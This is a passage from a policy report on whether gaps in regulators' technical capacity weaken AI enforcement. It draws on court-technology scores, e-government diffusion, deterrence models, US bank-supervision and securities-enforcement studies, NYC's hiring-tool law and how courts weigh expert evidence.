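| Estonia | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| France | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ireland | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Digital access covers the tools that the public and lawyers use to file and view cases and communicate with the court. Deployment scores range from 0.0 in Andorra and 0.2 in Cyprus to 8.5 in Hungary (8.3 in CEPEJ's text). Hungary and Romania both have more of these tools than Estonia, but Estonian courts and their users seem to do far more of their work with the tools they have.

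CEPEJ warns that at this stage its use figures "should not be used to compare different systems" or to judge the performance of any one of them. It had never collected such data before, and countries may have counted differently. Romania's 0.0 very probably stands for missing data, because no country reported that its electronic filing went entirely unused, while six had no figures for civil cases. If so, Romania's overall use score is also too low. Hungary's gap is harder to dismiss, but its size is uncertain. It is safer to conclude that courts in general use their tools less than they install them, because this holds for the averages and for most individual countries.

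In 2022, 22 of the 46 court systems could offer remote hearings in at least 95% of civil hearings. None of the 46 reported using them that often, 17 used them in a quarter of eligible hearings or fewer, and 15 had no figures. Low use is not necessarily a failing, since most courthouses had reopened by 2022 and a judge may have good reasons for wanting to see a witness in person.

Courts with more technology were not consistently faster. CEPEJ initially found no meaningful correlation between a country's technology deployment score and the estimated length of its cases. When it sorted countries into four groups by score, the highest-scoring group was generally the fastest, but the pattern was irregular in criminal cases. Wealth may also explain the link, if richer countries have both more technology and faster courts.

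The 2024 scores cannot show whether the weaker courts are catching up, because CEPEJ changed its questions after the previous edition. A new edition came out in December 2026 with 2025 data for 45 countries and three observer states, and CEPEJ will now publish one every year, according to the Council of Europe's *Efficiency and quality of justice in Europe* (2026). If the questions stay the same, a few more editions should allow individual countries to be tracked over time.

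### From video hearings to AI cases

The speed at which courts moved hearings online in 2020 is a poor guide to how fast regulators could build technical capacity. A court needed licences, cameras, someone to send out the links and permission to hold the hearing remotely, and it could get all of these within weeks. Texas bought Zoom licences for each of its judges early in the pandemic, and the judges went on doing a job they already knew. An authority that has to test CV-scoring software needs people with skills it may never have hired for, and hiring them takes longer than buying licences.

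A court that adopted video quickly and well probably has working routines that would help it with AI. Michigan published standards for virtual courtrooms in April 2020, with a toolkit to help its courts follow them. That required making decisions, coordinating many separate courts and telling staff what to do. Many UK regulators lacked such routines for AI. Nobody appears to have checked whether the courts that moved fastest in 2020 are now also better at finding and managing technical experts.

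A court's use of video hearings is almost no evidence of whether its judges can assess an AI system. In the CV case, the judge would have to decide whether the overall impact ratio or the ratio within each kind of job bears on the legal question. A judge who is good at statistics could do that in a court without video.

For the same reason, a low score should not count against a court's judges. Ireland scored 1.1 for deployment, yet its courts hear appeals against decisions about some of the world's largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. Whether those judges can follow the technical evidence depends on their training, the experts involved and the rules for using expert evidence.

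Courts in the same country can also differ widely, which national scores don't show. France had the most uneven deployment of any country in CEPEJ's data, scoring 1.8 for its civil courts and 6.6 for its administrative courts. Its scores for use were 1.8 and 5.3. A company that challenges a French regulator's fine will often go to the administrative courts, while a rejected job applicant who sues a private employer goes to the civil courts. Anyone comparing how countries enforce AI rules would need to look at the court or authority that handles each kind of case.

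## Whether lagging governments catch up: evidence from e-government

Records of e-government go back far enough to show whether slower countries catch up, unlike the Council of Europe's scores for court technology. The United Nations has surveyed its member states' online services since 2001, and American researchers began scoring state websites at about the same time. If governments that started late usually caught up, unequal technical capacity among AI regulators would seem much more likely to be temporary.

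### Why governments copy one another

Political scientists usually give four reasons for diffusion, the spread of a policy or technology from one government to others. A government may learn from others, adopting something because it worked elsewhere. It may compete, adopting a policy because it fears losing residents or businesses to a place that already has it. It may imitate a government it admires in order to look modern, whether or not the idea works. Or it may be coerced, when a lender or a higher authority such as the EU requires the change. These motives often mix. For example, a mayor who put parking fines online in 2001 may have read about another city's savings and also worried about being the last in the state to offer the service.

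Why a government copies another affects whether copying closes the gap between them. A government that wants the same results has to find out what made the original work, including the staff behind the website, while one that only wants to look modern can stop once the website is up.

Rich governments often adopt innovations early simply because they can afford them, so researchers need a way to separate the effect of wealth from the effect of copying other governments. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry developed the standard method in a 1990 study of state lotteries. For each year in which a state still had no lottery, they estimated how likely it was to adopt one, given its own finances and politics and the number of neighbours that already had one. If two states are otherwise alike and the one with more lottery neighbours is likelier to adopt, wealth cannot explain the difference.

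The method has limits because neighbouring states resemble each other in ways that nobody has measured, and a neighbour's influence could work through learning, imitation or competition (people cross borders to buy tickets, for example). Geography may also matter less than it did. LaCombe, Tolbert and Mossberger, in *Information and Policy Innovation in U.S. States*, argue that broadband has made it easier for governments to observe one another, in which case a state may be copying a distant one.

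### Websites spread faster than services

*Is Your Local Government Plugged In?* (Norris, Fletcher and Holden, 2001) reports on a survey sent to 3,749 American cities and counties in the autumn of 2000. About half replied, and 83% of those had a website, usually one less than three years old. Only 41 governments let residents pay taxes online, and 26 took online payments for tickets and fines. The true share with websites may have been lower, since places without one had less reason to return a survey about e-government.

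In a 2002 article, M. Jae Moon used the survey's data on cities and found that larger cities and those with a professional manager were more likely to have a website and had had one for longer. Size probably matters because larger cities have more staff. Among governments that answered a question about barriers, two-thirds named a lack of technical staff, 54% a lack of money, and only 12% a lack of support from elected officials. Officials may be reluctant to blame politicians in a survey, but the large difference is evidence against the view that political will matters more than skill.

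Many of these governments expected to move on quickly. Nearly a third of those that had or planned a website intended to take payments for fines online. Yet *Advancing E-Government at the Grassroots*, a 2005 article, still describes most American e-government as one-way, consisting of static pages, downloadable forms and e-mail addresses. Almost all governments had reached the first stage, but few had gone much further.

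American states provide better evidence on the later stages of e-government. All 50 had websites by 2000, so Tolbert, Mossberger and McNeal (2008), in *Institutions, Policy Innovation, and E-Government in the American States*, compared what the websites could do instead of when states adopted them. They used yearly scores by Darrell West of Brown University, whose team checked more than 1,500 state government sites in both 2000 and 2004 for features such as online services, card payments, privacy policies and access for disabled people. They tested which state characteristics were associated with higher scores between 2000 and 2004.

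States with better-organised IT management, such as a coordinating board, a chief information officer with real authority and common technical standards, scored higher for their websites. The effect was consistent but small. A state ten points ahead on IT management scored only about one point higher for its websites. States with professional legislatures, which have more staff, higher pay and longer sessions, also had better websites in most versions of the analysis. Having a separate IT department made no measurable difference.

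State revenue per resident did not predict better websites, but a larger economy and a better-educated population did. An earlier study, *Innovating in Digital Government in the American States* (McNeal, Tolbert and colleagues, 2003), used only data from 2000 and found that wealth and education hardly mattered, while officials' professional networks did. One explanation is that a basic website is cheap, so the idea spreads through professional contacts, while the harder work that follows favours richer states. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because the later one left out professional networks.

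The gaps between states' scores widened. In 2000 West's scores ranged from 29% for Rhode Island to 51% for Texas, and in 2004 from 26% for West Virginia to 56.6% for Tennessee. The standard deviation, roughly a state's typical distance from the average, grew from 5.2 points to 7.4. Part of this increase came from changes in West's scoring. He dropped features that nearly every site now had, such as an office phone number, and added newer ones. The weaker states had caught up on the old features, but by then the leaders were working on newer ones.

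Some states still moved far in the rankings. Delaware rose from 49th to ninth, and Iowa fell from 11th to 37th. Tolbert and colleagues suggest that some early leaders slipped because states that had bought the latest technology just before 2000 were unlikely to buy it again by 2004. *Building on Success*, a later study of the same states over seven years, found that adoption is cumulative, so moves like Delaware's were probably exceptions.

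### What the UN index measures

The best-known comparison between countries is the E-Government Development Index, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) publishes every two years. UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) defines it as the plain average of three other indices:

EGDI = (online services + telecommunications infrastructure + human capital) / 3

The overall score is the average of three indexes, each running from 0 to 1. The online services index measures what government websites offer, the infrastructure index covers things like internet access, and the human capital index is mostly about education. Suppose a country scores 0.30 for online services and 0.60 for each of the other two, for an overall score of 0.50. If its phone companies then build enough to raise the infrastructure score to 0.90, the overall score rises to 0.60 even though the government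 has done nothing. The government would have had to double its online services score to achieve the same rise.

Lagging governments can gain ground. Pakistan climbed 17 places in the 2026 UN E-Government Survey, and Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan makes significant progress in UN EGDI* (2026) reports that telecommunications was the component that improved fastest. South Korea took first place from Denmark despite a weaker score for online services, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026).

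The index also does not measure how many people use the services or whether they like them. In Africa, mobile broadband reaches 92% of people but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to industry figures reported in allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). Even where people use online services, satisfaction can fall. In Rwanda's official governance scorecard for 2026, citizens' satisfaction fell by 13.6 percentage points for filing court cases online and by 5.6 points for Irembo, the government's online services platform, according to allAfrica's *A Look At Rwanda's Governance Performance Across Eight Areas* (2026).

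### Is the gap between countries closing?

The 2026 edition came out on 19 November. The table compares its scores with the 2024 scores in UN DESA's *Country Data*. The 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), except the African average, which is the 2024 average, calculated from 54 countries' scores, increased by the 10.5% that Xinhua reports.

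| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries scoring 0.50 or more | 138 | 151 |
| Countries scoring 0.25 to 0.50 | 44 | 33 |
| Countries scoring below 0.25 | 11 | 10 |
| World average | 0.6382 | 0.6675 |
| African average | 0.4247 | 0.4693 |
| Gap between the two averages | 0.2135 | 0.1982 |

The gap between Africa and the world average shrank by about 7% in two years. If it keeps shrinking by the same number of points every two years, Africa will reach the average in about 26 years. Africa is therefore catching up, though slowly, and the index's cap of 1 helps narrow the gap. A leader such as Denmark, which scored 0.9847 in 2024, can hardly pull further ahead even if its services keep improving.

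Countries with middling scores seem to be improving fastest. Pakistan's score rose by 23%, from 0.51 to about 0.63. China's rose from 0.8718 to 0.8743, according to Shang's *联合国调查：全球电子政务水平提升但地区差距明显* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Countries that were already fairly connected and had a working civil service have been able to improve quickly.

The lowest-scoring countries have done worse. Eleven scored below 0.25 in 2024 and ten did in 2026. Xinhua reports that the least developed countries raised their average by 16%, compared with 4.6% for the world, but a large percentage rise from a low score can be a small gain in points. The Central African Republic had the lowest score in 2024, 0.0947. A 16% rise would have added 0.015, about half of what the world average gained, so the country would have fallen further behind. If its score rose 16% with every edition, it would take seven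 editions, or fourteen years, to reach 0.25.

About 1.95 billion people live in countries below the world average for e-government, 53 million more than in 2024. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that any of these countries got worse, since a country can improve and still drop below the average, which is also rising.

Infrastructure can improve while institutions worsen. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026) found that infrastructure improved more than any other part of African governance between 2016 and 2025, while the rule of law and justice worsened for over 80% of the continent's people. Digitisation helped improve access to public records, but judicial impartiality, which is closer to what an enforcer needs, deteriorated most among the rule-of-law measures.

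### Institutions that only look right

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that gaps can last because governments copy the outward form of successful institutions without the abilities behind it. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after animals that survive by looking like a more dangerous species. It persists because form is easy to check. A lender can see within a day whether a country has an anti-corruption agency, but finding out whether the agency catches anyone takes years. The government is credited with reform and faces less pressure to build an agency that works.

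They also warn of "premature load bearing", in which outsiders see something that looks like a modern agency and give it a modern agency's workload. For example, staff who might have learned to handle twenty simple cases receive two thousand difficult ones and handle none properly.

Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries, estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in developing and transitional countries failed totally, 50% failed partially and 15% succeeded. He blamed the gap between a system's design and the conditions in which it had to work. For example, a land registry designed for clerks who update records every day will fail in an office where they do so twice a year, however good the software. His estimate was rough and is now more than twenty years old, and big government IT projects go wrong in rich countries too.

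Every agency exists before it has a record, so one copied from another country may still become effective. Mimicry is a good explanation for an agency's inactivity only if the agency still does little after several years with funding and cases to work on. Most AI regulators are too new to judge this way.

### AI policies without regulators

Several governments have nonetheless promised far more AI oversight than they can yet deliver. Chowdhury and Das (2026) describe four of them in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. Both worked in Bangladesh's civil service before moving to the University of Melbourne.

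Bangladesh's AI policy of early 2026 proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with court-like powers. The country's major government databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the new bodies, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most with no background in machine learning. The seven bodies would also have to compete for the few people who have that background. Yet Bangladesh scored 0.6570 on the UN E-Government Development Index in 2024, above the world average, which is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of technical capacity.

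Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023 at an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years. By the end of that year it had raised $1.2 million, or under 2%. In April 2026 its Responsible AI Office had still not opened. An office of the same name that Ghana promised in 2023 did not exist either. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council that the government had not set up nearly six years later.

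Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all wrote these policies with help from Germany's development agency and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation. Even if the advice was excellent, advisers can pass on a policy's design much more easily than they can provide trained staff.

Despite their title, Chowdhury and Das mostly describe policies and strategies, which set out plans rather than rules that companies could break. Their cases are weaker evidence that enforcement has failed than that governments announce bodies before they can staff them. Rich countries do this too, as with Denmark's AI law, which came without a supervisor.

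Income still seems to make a great difference. Chowdhury and Das report that the AGILE Index 2025, which compares AI governance in 40 countries, puts high-income countries more than 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in the ability to carry out regulation. The comparison leaves out the poorest countries and covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing. Chowdhury and Das call the gap structural and reject a lack of political will as the cause. Rwanda's missing $75 million fits that explanation, but Ghana's cabinet took more than two years to approve a strategy it already had, which looks at least partly like a matter of priorities.

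Meanwhile, governments' own use of AI is spreading quickly, helped by the fact that an official can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. A survey of 60 economies in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* found governments using it at all income levels, often informally and ahead of official guidance. On this evidence, technology adoption will probably even out across countries long before technical capacity does.

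### Late starters that caught up

Estonia is the usual example of a country that came from behind. Its government had little modern computing when the country regained independence in 1991, but in 2024 it ranked second in the world on the UN's e-government index. Starting late helped because there were few old systems to replace. Estonia also built its systems in a sensible order. It began putting computers and internet connections into schools in 1997. In 2001 it launched X-Road, which lets government databases exchange data securely, and in 2002 it introduced a compulsory digital identity card. It added online voting in 2005, after the systems that voting depended on were in place.

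Ukraine is harder to dismiss as a special case than Estonia, which has about 1.3 million people, rich Nordic neighbours and, since 2004, EU membership. Ukraine is much larger and poorer, and it was at war when it scored 0.8841 in 2024, just ahead of France. Its data exchange system draws on Estonian technology. This looks like learning, because Ukraine adopted a working component and the expertise that came with it, then built services on top.

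Money can also raise a country's ranking quickly. The United Arab Emirates moved from 11th place into the top ten between 2024 and 2026. South Korea took longer. *Modularization of Korea's Development Experience* (2011) dates the foundation stage of the country's e-government programme to 1987–1996 and the stage of full promotion to 1996–2002.

An AI regulator that starts late has some of Estonia's advantages because it can borrow another authority's test scripts, but it will still have to train the people who run them.

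## Whether weaker capacity means weaker enforcement

A regulator that needs years to train its staff may do little harm in the meantime if most companies comply anyway, or if a few large fines frighten the rest. Economists usually approach this with a simple model of deterrence. A company complies if complying costs less than the penalty it expects for a breach, which is the chance that a breach ends in a fine (p) multiplied by the size of the fine (F):

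comply if cost of compliance < p × F

Suppose compliance costs a company €1 million and the fine is €10 million. If one breach in five ends in a fine, breaking the rule costs €2 million on average, so complying is cheaper. If only one breach in twenty does, the average cost is €500,000, and a company that cares only about money will break the rule.

| Chance that a breach ends in a fine | Average cost of a breach, with a €10 million fine | Fine above which compliance pays |
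|---|---|---|
| 20% | €2 million | €5 million |
| 10% | €1 million | €10 million |
| 5% | €500,000 | €20 million |
| 1% | €100,000 | €100 million |

The chance in the first column covers the whole enforcement chain, so it may be low even for an authority that finds breaches easily but loses its appeals.

As the last column implies, a weak authority can partly make up for poor detection with bigger fines. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, point out that a regulator with few staff can still deter if it picks its cases well and punishes severely. But the law usually limits the fine. Under the EU AI Act's cap for most breaches, a company with a turnover of €400 million risks at most €15 million. With a 5% chance of being fined, its expected loss is at most €750,000, less than the €1 million cost of complying. A small company cannot pay more than it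 owns, so raising the fine beyond that point has no further effect. Larger fines also give companies more reason to fight. A company facing a €100 million fine can sensibly spend €5 million on lawyers and statisticians, which lowers the chance that the fine is upheld, especially if the authority cannot explain its own tests.

Bigger fines do even less when an authority cannot reliably tell good software from bad. Suppose compliance costs €1 million, and the authority fines 20% of the companies that break the rule but also, by mistake, 12% of those that comply. With a €10 million fine, breaking the rule costs €2 million on average, while complying costs €2.2 million, including €1.2 million in mistaken fines. Doubling the fine would make compliance worthwhile again, but compliant companies would then pay an average of €2.4 million in mistaken fines. If the authority fined both groups equally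 often, no fine would be large enough to make compliance worthwhile. An authority that relied on the overall impact ratio in the CV-scoring case could easily make such mistakes.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Many comply because customers ask about it or because their managers think the rule is right, and few know their chances of a fine. Evidence is therefore needed to judge how much a weak enforcer matters, and the most useful studies are those in which the enforcer changes but the rule stays the same.

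### The same bank under two supervisors

The supervision of state-chartered banks in the United States comes close to an experiment. Each bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, which insures deposits. To spare banks two examinations a year, a 1994 law led the two supervisors to take turns, switching every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) followed 6,626 banks through these rotations between 1996 and 2010. Because the calendar decided which supervisor came next, neither should have examined banks in systematically worse condition.

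Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), called CAMELS after its six components, such as capital and management. Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state ratings for the same bank, roughly as if one federal examination in ten were a full point harsher. Ratings rarely change, and this difference is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse, while state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal supervisors as about twice as likely to downgrade, though their counts give a ratio nearer 1.6.

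The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more overdue loans, held slightly more capital and made lower profits. These effects were small, but they suggest that some of the bad loans already existed and that banks acknowledged them when a stricter examiner was in charge.

Strictness is only an advantage if the stricter supervisor is right, and the federal supervisors seem to have been right, at least on average. A gap one standard deviation larger between a bank's past federal and state ratings raised its likelihood of later severe distress by about 40%, even after allowing for the level of the bank's ratings and for general disagreement between its supervisors. Lending grew no more slowly under federal supervision, so the extra strictness did not visibly harm borrowers in the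 short run.

Some defenders of split supervision think the two supervisors work together as good cop and bad cop, with banks confiding in the gentler one. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, also discusses this idea. Agarwal and colleagues doubt it, because state examiners partly reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need checking. They also found that ratings improved, relative to those of similar national banks, at banks that had faced both supervisors in every cycle and faced only one at a time after the rotation began.

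State regulators objected to some of the data and to two of the four researchers working in the Federal Reserve system, according to *Sumit Agarwal*, an article about the study. These objections are a fair reason to read the study's explanations with care, but they matter less for its basic finding, which rests on ratings that examiners had already given.

The explanations fall under three headings: concern for the local economy, lack of resources, and capture, meaning that regulators serve the industry they oversee.

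Concern for the local economy mattered most. Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the federal-state gap was about 50% larger. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a measurable difference. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, were closer to the federal standard. But these results only just passed the loosest conventional test of significance, and the training result disappeared when the researchers added another measure of examiner quality.

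That other measure was the share of state examiners who later found jobs in private finance, taken from online CVs. It had a larger effect, about a quarter of the gap. States with more such moves were stricter, the opposite of what would be expected if regulators went easy on banks in the hope of being hired. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that banks were hiring the better examiners, and they found no support for capture. Strictness could itself make examiners more valuable recruits, but the hope of being hired would then be a reason to be strict. In the version published in 2014, they write that resources mattered only "to some extent", which is about as much as the figures support.

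### Staff, budgets and stock markets

An influential 2006 study comparing countries, by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, found that public enforcement of securities law did little for stock markets, and the World Bank repeated this conclusion in its advice to governments. The study measured enforcement by regulators' formal powers, such as whether they could issue orders to companies. Jackson and Roe measured staff and budgets instead, and found that countries with similar laws could differ enormously in these resources. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight. France scored high on formal powers, but its regulator's budget, relative to the economy, was about a third of the average.

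The results changed when the calculation included staff and budgets. Countries that spent more on their securities regulator had larger stock markets, more listed companies and more new listings. A budget one standard deviation above average was associated with a stock market almost twice the average size. Regulators' formal powers mostly no longer predicted market outcomes.

These figures need some discounting. They cover at most 53 countries, and a few financial centres, such as Hong Kong and Luxembourg, have both huge markets and huge regulators. When Jackson and Roe used a method that reduces the influence of such outliers, staffing was significant in only eight of 20 tests, down from 19. More seriously, a large stock market creates both investors who demand protection and the tax revenue to pay for it, and Jackson and Roe themselves think causation runs both ways. *Public Enforcement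 of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) recounts later studies that also contradict the claim that public enforcement hardly matters.

*Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) followed a single regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, from shortly after the Second World War to 2010, which avoided comparisons between countries. When the Commission's resources grew, it became more active and companies complied better. This is closer to what a finance ministry funding an AI regulator would want to know, since it measures compliance, while Jackson and Roe measured the size of markets. But legislatures often raise an agency's budget when they want it to be tougher, for instance after a scandal. Companies can see this too, so the added resources may not be the only reason they complied better.

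The most careful international study, Christensen, Hail and Leuz's *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2011, revised 2016), looked at two EU directives, one against insider trading and market manipulation and the other on what listed companies must disclose. Every member state had to write both directives into national law, but they did so at different times over two to three years, mostly because some parliaments work more slowly than others. If trading improved in each country just after its own law took effect, the law was probably the reason.

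The researchers measured liquidity, which is how cheaply investors can buy and sell shares, for 4,846 companies in 26 countries. Liquidity should rise when insiders cheat less, because other investors have less need to protect themselves against better-informed traders. It rose by about 11% after the first directive and 9% after the second.

The gains varied widely between countries. They were greatest where regulation had been good beforehand and the government implemented the new rules strictly. There were none where earlier regulation had been poor and implementation was weak. Strict implementation made a significant difference only in countries that already regulated well. The common rules left the countries further apart than before, although Christensen and colleagues had thought the weaker countries might gain most because they had most to learn.

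This second finding is less secure than the first. The staggered dates show that the directives improved trading on average, but not why some countries gained more, because countries with good regulators also tend to have better courts, more experienced investors and other advantages. The measure of earlier regulation was also broad, rating a government's general ability to make and carry out sound policy, though narrower measures gave similar results. The weaker countries may also have had a sensible reason to do less, if they expected little benefit from rules that cost money to enforce.

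### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, is the only AI rule with a record anything like this. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and to tell candidates about the tool.

Few employers seem to have published an audit or notified candidates. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found published audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Nobody can say how many of the rest were breaking the law, which is the problem the title refers to. An employer that publishes nothing may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition, and the law leaves that decision largely to the employer.

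Published audits are hard to check too. The city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Auditors can also leave out some of the historical data if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the law's weak points. They sell audit software, so they have an interest in more thorough audits. But an official who only confirms that an employer has posted a table of impact ratios would miss both problems.

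According to DLA Piper, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the law's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had done little checking on its own initiative and relied mainly on complaints, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. The lost test calls to the city's hotline help explain the low number, although the auditors made only 12 calls.

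Widespread compliance is an unlikely explanation for why a city of more than eight million people produced only two complaints. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, and applicants in those cases often did not know that software had screened them. So the employers who ignored the law most completely were the least likely to attract a complaint, and they ran less risk than employers who published a flawed audit.

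RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) describes the 17 potential breaches that auditors found among the 32 companies both bodies reviewed as cases the department had missed. The department had found one breach. If the auditors were right about all 17, the department caught about 6% of the breaches, and if they were right about only half, it caught about 11%.

One breach at the top rate of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 over a year, which would deter most employers if they expected to pay it. But at a 1% chance of a penalty, the expected penalty is about $5,500, and an employer saves money on average by skipping any audit that costs more than that. Nobody has measured the real chance, but 1% does not look unreasonably low given two complaints in two years.

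The case leaves little doubt that enforcement was weak, but it is poor evidence of how much a lack of technical skill contributed. The law lets employers judge whether it applies to them, which would hamper even an excellent regulator. No other city has enforced the same law with better staff. The closest comparison is the double review of the 32 companies, but the auditors were looking for failures and may have spent more time on each company.

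### Lack of skill or lack of will

People who think political will matters more than technical skill would say that a lax regulator usually knows enough to act but holds back because the politicians it answers to, or the voters, want it to.

The bank study is the best evidence for this view. Examiners' skills don't decline when unemployment rises, so a gap that widens in hard times looks like a change in willingness. Workload is probably not the main reason the gap widens. A recession does leave the same examiners with many more bad loans to review, but federal examiners would also be busier, and the number of examiners per bank made no difference.

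Other evidence also suggests that capacity alone does not determine enforcement. Jackson and Roe note that the American and British securities regulators had similar resources, yet the Americans imposed many more sanctions, while the British preferred other forms of supervision. The US federal agencies that complied better with a later AI duty fit this pattern, as does New York's department, which never consulted the city's technology office. In European data protection, a similar dispute concerns whether the authorities that handle the largest companies are too small or too friendly to them.

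However, resources are often treated as evidence of skill when they also reflect political will. Jackson and Roe acknowledge this, writing that a large budget shows that politicians have "given the agency the go-ahead to enforce financial rules". A government that dislikes a law can underfund the agency that enforces it. Their study therefore cannot separate skill from will, and neither can the one on the Securities and Exchange Commission. The EU study has the same problem. It counted fines, powers, enforcement actions and the growth of the regulator's staff as signs of strict implementation, but a government can be strict on any of these because it has the capacity or because it has the will.

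Only the bank study comes close to showing whether weaker capacity means weaker enforcement. It holds the rule and the bank constant, and it measures local economic conditions and examiner quality separately. Both seem to affect enforcement, the local economy roughly twice as much. But the rotation between federal and state supervisors establishes only that the two behave differently. The evidence for the reasons comes from comparing states, and the researchers tested the two explanations in separate calculations, so the ratio is rough.

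Applying that ratio to AI would also be a mistake. State bank examiners did a job their departments had done for generations, and they had an agreed rating scale and a federal colleague's last report to consult. Even the least skilled could read a balance sheet. Some AI regulators have nobody who can do the equivalent, and differences in skill are likely to matter more when some enforcers have almost none.

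The chance that a breach ends in a fine depends on an authority's willingness to open cases multiplied by its ability to prove them. If an authority opens half the cases it should and can prove a fifth of those, one breach in ten ends in a fine, which is the break-even point in the opening example. Doubling either its willingness or its skill raises the chance to 20%. An authority that opens only one case in twenty would reach just 5% even if it won every one, so sending it more engineers would not be enough to make compliance cheaper than breaking the rules. The chance is also 5% for an authority that opens every case but can prove only one in twenty. This interaction would also explain why strict implementation of the EU directives helped only where regulation was already good.

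New York may soon provide a before-and-after comparison. The department has promised changes, and New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how these tools affect employees. But a new mayor took office in January 2026, weeks after the audit came out, so if penalties start to appear, it will be hard to tell whether better routines or new political leadership produced them. A cleaner test would need an enforcer with several regional offices under one leadership, where some offices receive engineers a year or two before the others.

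## How courts judge technical evidence about AI

A company can usually challenge a regulator's finding in court, so enforcement depends on which findings judges will uphold. If every company appeals, an authority that proves 40% of breaches but loses half the appeals deters no better than one that proves 20% and never loses. Courts also affect cases that settle, because a company that doubts a judge will accept the authority's statistics has little reason to offer a generous settlement.

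### What the judge has to decide

Suppose the authority in the CV-scoring case fines the software's maker, and the maker appeals. The judge first has to decide whether the paired-CV test is valid. The maker may object that the testers invented the CVs, or that they tested the March version of the software although the rejected woman applied in April. The second objection matters only if the April update changed the scoring. The authority can settle this by rerunning the test on the April version, if it can get a copy.

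Error rates are easy to misread. The maker of software that screens applicants may tell a court that it is 90% accurate, but if only 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everybody would be 90% accurate too. Very small error rates can also mislead. If a face recognition system wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 10,000, police who compare a suspect with a million photographs should expect about 100 wrong matches.

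Even a proven bias may not have harmed a particular applicant. Suppose 400 people applied for a job and the recruiters read the top 60 CVs. If a penalty for career breaks moved a woman from 45th place to 130th, the recruiters didn't read her CV because of the penalty. If it moved her from 180th to 260th, they wouldn't have read it anyway. A regulator can often fine a company for the bias itself, but someone suing over a lost job generally has to show that the bias caused the loss. The same test result may therefore support a fine but not damages.

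The maker may also refuse to hand over its software because it is a trade secret. Judges can limit disclosure to outside lawyers and experts who promise confidentiality, but they need some idea of what is worth disclosing. The paired-CV test requires a working copy of the software but not its source code. A judge who knows this can order access to the copy and leave the code secret.

### Borrowing expertise

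In American courts, most technical knowledge comes from expert witnesses hired by the parties. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to screen them. The side offering an expert has to show that the testimony will probably help, is based on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The screening grew out of *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The Court suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it.

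Paired-CV tests should do well under *Daubert*, because social scientists have sent out matched job applications for decades. Evaluations of general-purpose models are more vulnerable, since many of these tests are new and lack agreed standards or known error rates. A judge could properly exclude such a test, and the regulator would then lose because the method was too new, however competent its staff.

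Federal judges may also appoint their own expert, though they seldom do. The parties normally pay, which may be hard for someone like a rejected job applicant. Judges may instead appoint a special master, a temporary officer who handles a technical part of the case and reports back, but they can delegate only so much. In 1997 the judge in the government's case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year, partly because it gave him too much of the judge's own job. In Germany and much of the rest of continental Europe, courts routinely choose the expert themselves, so the parties' money matters less and the judge's choice of expert matters more.

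### The stalled rule on AI evidence

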